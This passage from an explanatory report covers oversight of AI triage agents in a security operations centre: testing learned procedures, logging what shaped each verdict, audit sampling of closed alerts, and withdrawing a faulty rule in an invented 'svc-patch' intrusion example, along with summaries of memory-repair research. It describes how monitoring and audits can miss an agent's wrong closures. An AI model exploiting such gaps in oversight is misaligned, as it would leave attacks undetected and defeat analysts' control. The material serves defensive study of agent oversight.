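| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% and 0% | 88% and 98% |

The skill for suspicious programs missed none of the 40 attacks among the 100 past alerts used to test it, but the agent still closed about 12 of the 60 later attack alerts. If the test had used new alerts, catching all 40 attacks would have ruled out a missed-attack rate above about 7%. But the model had revised the skill on those same alerts, and the later ones may also have been different. A skill from a rival method passed the same test and then closed over 40% of the later attack alerts. The final test therefore needs alerts that were not used to write the procedure, preferably more recent ones.

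The number of attacks in the test also matters. The past alerts about stolen password data included only 8 attacks, and a skill that misses 31% of attacks would still catch all 8 about one time in twenty.

When the known answers are analysts' own decisions, replay also marks a rule as correct if it repeats an analyst's mistake. In the svc-patch example, the SOC had recorded the first intrusion as routine maintenance, so a rule that did the same would pass. Simulated attacks avoid this problem because the tester knows the truth. The agent should also have to search for the evidence again, as it does in ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues. If the tester supplies the records found by an earlier investigation, the test cannot reveal a bad search.

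Testing the agent without the skill as well keeps a SOC from crediting the skill with work the agent would have done anyway. With the skill, the agent closed 76% of the false alarms about suspicious programs, compared with 68% without it. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) describes an exam built on this comparison. In one exam, the model Nemotron passed 471 of 600 task variants with a skill and 457 without it. The skill failed the exam because the gain of about two percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance.

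A procedure that passes testing can still start with limited authority, such as suggesting closures for an analyst to confirm. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports that more capable systems increasingly admit skills in stages and can demote or quarantine them later. It also warns that a check for harmful changes covers only the cases someone chose to test.

### Recording what influenced each verdict

Once a procedure is in use, the SOC needs to know which verdicts it may have affected. For every alert, the software should save the version of each procedure the agent read, the past cases it read, its searches and their results, the model version, the verdict and any actions taken. Past cases are easy to leave out, but the agent can copy a wrong verdict from one, just as it can follow a faulty procedure.

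These records show what the agent read, but not whether that information changed the verdict. Wang and colleagues, who described error reproduction, also distinguish exposure from influence. When tracing an error, it is safer to start with all the cases in which the agent was exposed to the rule, because they include every case the rule could have affected.

Even small gaps in the records can cause withdrawal to miss many of the items affected by an error. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds everything an agent derived from a faulty item and takes it out of use. With complete records, no affected item stayed in use. When the researchers removed 1% of the links between items, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did, probably because a missing link can hide an item and everything derived from it.

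### Auditing closed alerts

Some wrong closures will get past every test, so someone has to recheck a sample of closed alerts. Suppose a share *m* of the closed alerts are really attacks. The chance that *n* random checks find none is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n*

| Checks with no attack found | Time at 20 checks a day | Upper limit on the share of attacks |
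|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 days | 3% |
| 300 | 15 days | 1% |
| 3,000 | 150 days | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 4 years | 0.01% |

Even a limit of 0.1% provides little assurance if attacks are rare. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, an agent that closes every alert is wrong on only 0.1% of them, so 150 days of clean checks would only just rule it out.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they recheck. If they missed 46%, as Bono's analysts did when shown a wrong "harmless" verdict, the SOC would need about 5,600 checks to establish the same limit. Reviewers should therefore recheck alerts without seeing the agent's verdict.

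Simulated attacks reveal an agent's faults sooner than random checks of closed alerts, because every simulation tests the agent on an attack. If an agent misses 10% of attacks, about 30 simulations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. If one in 1,000 alerts in ordinary work is an attack, only about one closed alert in 10,000 would be a missed attack. Random checks would have to cover about 30,000 closed alerts to give the same chance, which would take four years. But simulations cover only attacks that someone thought of, and random checks can find others.

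Sampling closed alerts separately for each procedure also helps, because a wrong rule's mistakes are concentrated in a small group of alerts. If the SOC closed 1,000 alerts a day and rechecked 20 at random, it would have had only a 6% chance of picking at least one of the intruder's three alerts over the seven Sundays when the first svc-patch rule was in force.

Now suppose the SOC has 28 procedures for closing alerts and rechecks five closures from each every week, which is the same workload of 140 checks. The agent closed about six alerts each Sunday under the svc-patch rule, so an analyst would recheck nearly all of them and almost certainly find the intruder. To estimate the overall share of missed attacks from this sample, the SOC has to weight each procedure's result by its number of closures.

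Chen and colleagues designed REFINE to include sampled checks. If a check finds a missed attack, the software builds a new skill from the latest alerts rather than adding to the old one, because past decisions may no longer suit the company.

### Withdrawing a procedure

Suppose one of these checks finds something. On Monday 1 June, an analyst rechecks an alert that the agent closed under its second svc-patch rule, the overnight one. The commands came from an unfamiliar computer. The rest of the invented example might go like this:

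1. *Stop the intruder.* The team ends the svc-patch sessions and changes the password, which delays the next update.
2. *Take the suspect material out of use.* The agent can no longer read the overnight rule or any svc-patch case. The SOC keeps copies as evidence.
3. *Trace what the rule came from and what came from it.* The records lead back to the Sunday rule and the first closure. They also lead forward to a saved search, which the agent wrote in May to leave out "routine" svc-patch activity.
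4. *Reopen every case that any of these items touched.* Analysts start with the newest, because the intruder may still be active elsewhere. They work without the old verdicts.

| Cases | What the agent relied on | Reopened | Attack alerts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The update window in the calendar | 1 | 1 |
| 8 March to 19 April | The Sunday rule | 40 | 3 |
| 26 April and 3 May | Stored svc-patch cases, with no rule in force | 11 | 1 |
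| 4 to 31 May | The overnight rule | 30 | 3 |
| Other alerts in May | The saved search | 9 | 1 |
| Total | | 91 | 9 |

5. *Correct the records.* Nine cases become attacks. The other 82 return to the agent's memory with the evidence that justified closing them, such as the name of the update server.
6. *Remove the derived lessons.* The SOC deletes the overnight rule and the saved search, along with any summary that repeats their conclusion.
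7. *Write and test a replacement.* The new rule has to escalate all nine attack alerts, then pass on new simulated attacks and on alerts that nobody used to write it.

Reopening all 91 cases at 15 minutes each would take about 23 hours. Deleting the overnight rule takes a minute but leaves the other 90 cases closed, including eight attack alerts. The agent could then write the rule again from those cases, as it did on 4 May.

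Tracing only the two rules would have found 70 cases and six attack alerts. It would have missed the first intrusion, which shows how long the attacker has had access, and an alert about a copied payroll file. The agent had closed that alert because of the saved search, which returned nothing because it left out the account that copied the file.

Most memory software doesn't support this kind of withdrawal. Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems after a source item had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. Their own software withdraws all affected items before it repairs any, so the agent cannot use a bad item during the repair. However, this leaves the agent with a smaller memory. After a deletion, the software could safely restore only 22% of the repairable items in one test and 5% in another.

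In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when someone corrects a source but leaves an outdated conclusion in an agent's memory. The agent answered yes-or-no questions about an invented supply chain. It was right 90.7% of the time with the outdated conclusion in memory and 99.6% after the conclusion was removed.

Only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong. For example, if either a scheduled update or an approved repair is enough to show that an alert was harmless, a mistake in the schedule doesn't change the verdict as long as the repair was real. The researchers also had a language model note which facts supported each conclusion. These notes covered only about half of the derived conclusions, including at least 95% of the wrong ones.

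Chae and colleagues could check every conclusion against a known answer, whereas a SOC has to reopen a case to find the right answer. The SOC could use similar notes to decide which cases to reopen first, but shouldn't use them as a reason to skip the rest.

Repairing too little lets the error return. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that traces what a faulty memory affected, keeps anything with independent support, and repeats only the steps needed for a correct answer. On 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, it corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% when the language model decided.

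Part of the problem may be that the method keeps a conclusion if even one of its sources is sound. For example, a verdict of "routine maintenance" may depend on both a scheduled update and the right computer, but the method would keep the verdict even if only the schedule were sound. The method also cannot undo actions outside the agent's memory or recover stolen payroll files.

If the SOC has trained a model on the 91 verdicts, withdrawing the records does not undo what the model learned from them. In a test on a small tool-using model, Zhao and colleagues found that withdrawing stored items barely changed what the model had learned. Changing only the model left 83.4% of later actions relying on outdated stored items, so they had to change the model and withdraw the items.

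### Memory designs that limit wrong lessons

A SOC would have less to withdraw if its agent stored fewer unchecked lessons. Three designs address this, but they were tested on different tasks, none involving security alerts, so their scores don't show which design is best.

WikiTrace, by Lee and colleagues, links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. The agent reads all the lessons at the start of a task. It is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails. The links raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2. The agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it could usually solve without memory, compared with 6.5% when the lessons had no links. Each task cost 17% more than with unlinked lessons.

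A link lets the agent check a lesson against its source, but the lesson may still be wrong. The agent with links led the version without them by 10.4 points when it opened a source after something had gone wrong, and by 3.7 points otherwise. This is a weakness for triage, because nothing visibly goes wrong when an agent closes a case that was a real attack. A SOC would have to make the agent open the source before every closure that relies on a lesson. The design also puts every lesson into the prompt, so the prompt grows with the memory.

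Anti-Persistence, by Wang and colleagues, keeps records of past runs and their outcomes but stores no lessons drawn from them. For a new task, the agent either reads similar records directly or turns them into temporary advice, which the software discards afterwards. Its average success rate was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that only reread past runs and 49.0% for one that stored rules. It also used the fewest model calls on average.

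When the researchers stored the advice instead of discarding it, success on household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Discarding the advice after each case would have prevented both svc-patch rules, but the agent could still have drawn the same conclusion again each Sunday from the wrongly closed cases. People also can't approve advice in advance if the agent writes it anew for each case. A SOC should therefore save a copy that auditors can read but the agent can't.

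The third design allows lasting skills, but only from runs with a verified outcome. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) is the company Zep AI's evaluation of its own product, which uses this design. A tool, an authorised person or an outside system has to confirm that a run succeeded, and the agent's own report of success doesn't count. Each skill cites the events that support it, and deleting one of those events immediately disables every skill that cites it.

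Claude Opus 5.5 attempted tasks in banking, everyday apps and office operations, and the service turned its verified successes into skills. Three cheaper models then solved 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points more of the same tasks with the skills than without. In banking, the gain was 17.0 points on tasks that Opus had solved every time, but only 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved, where there was no success to learn from. In a separate test with a small model, skills also helped with household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, but the main tests were not designed to measure performance on new tasks. Tokens per solved task fell by 7% to 45% in banking, but rose by up to 44% in most of the tests on shorter app tasks.

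Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the service confirms who verified a result, but not that the result is true. By default, it can also put a skill into use after a single verified run, without testing the skill first. Customers can require human approval or their own tests. If an analyst had accepted the agent's verdict on 1 March, the first svc-patch closure would have counted as a verified success, and without either check the agent could have learned the Sunday rule from it.
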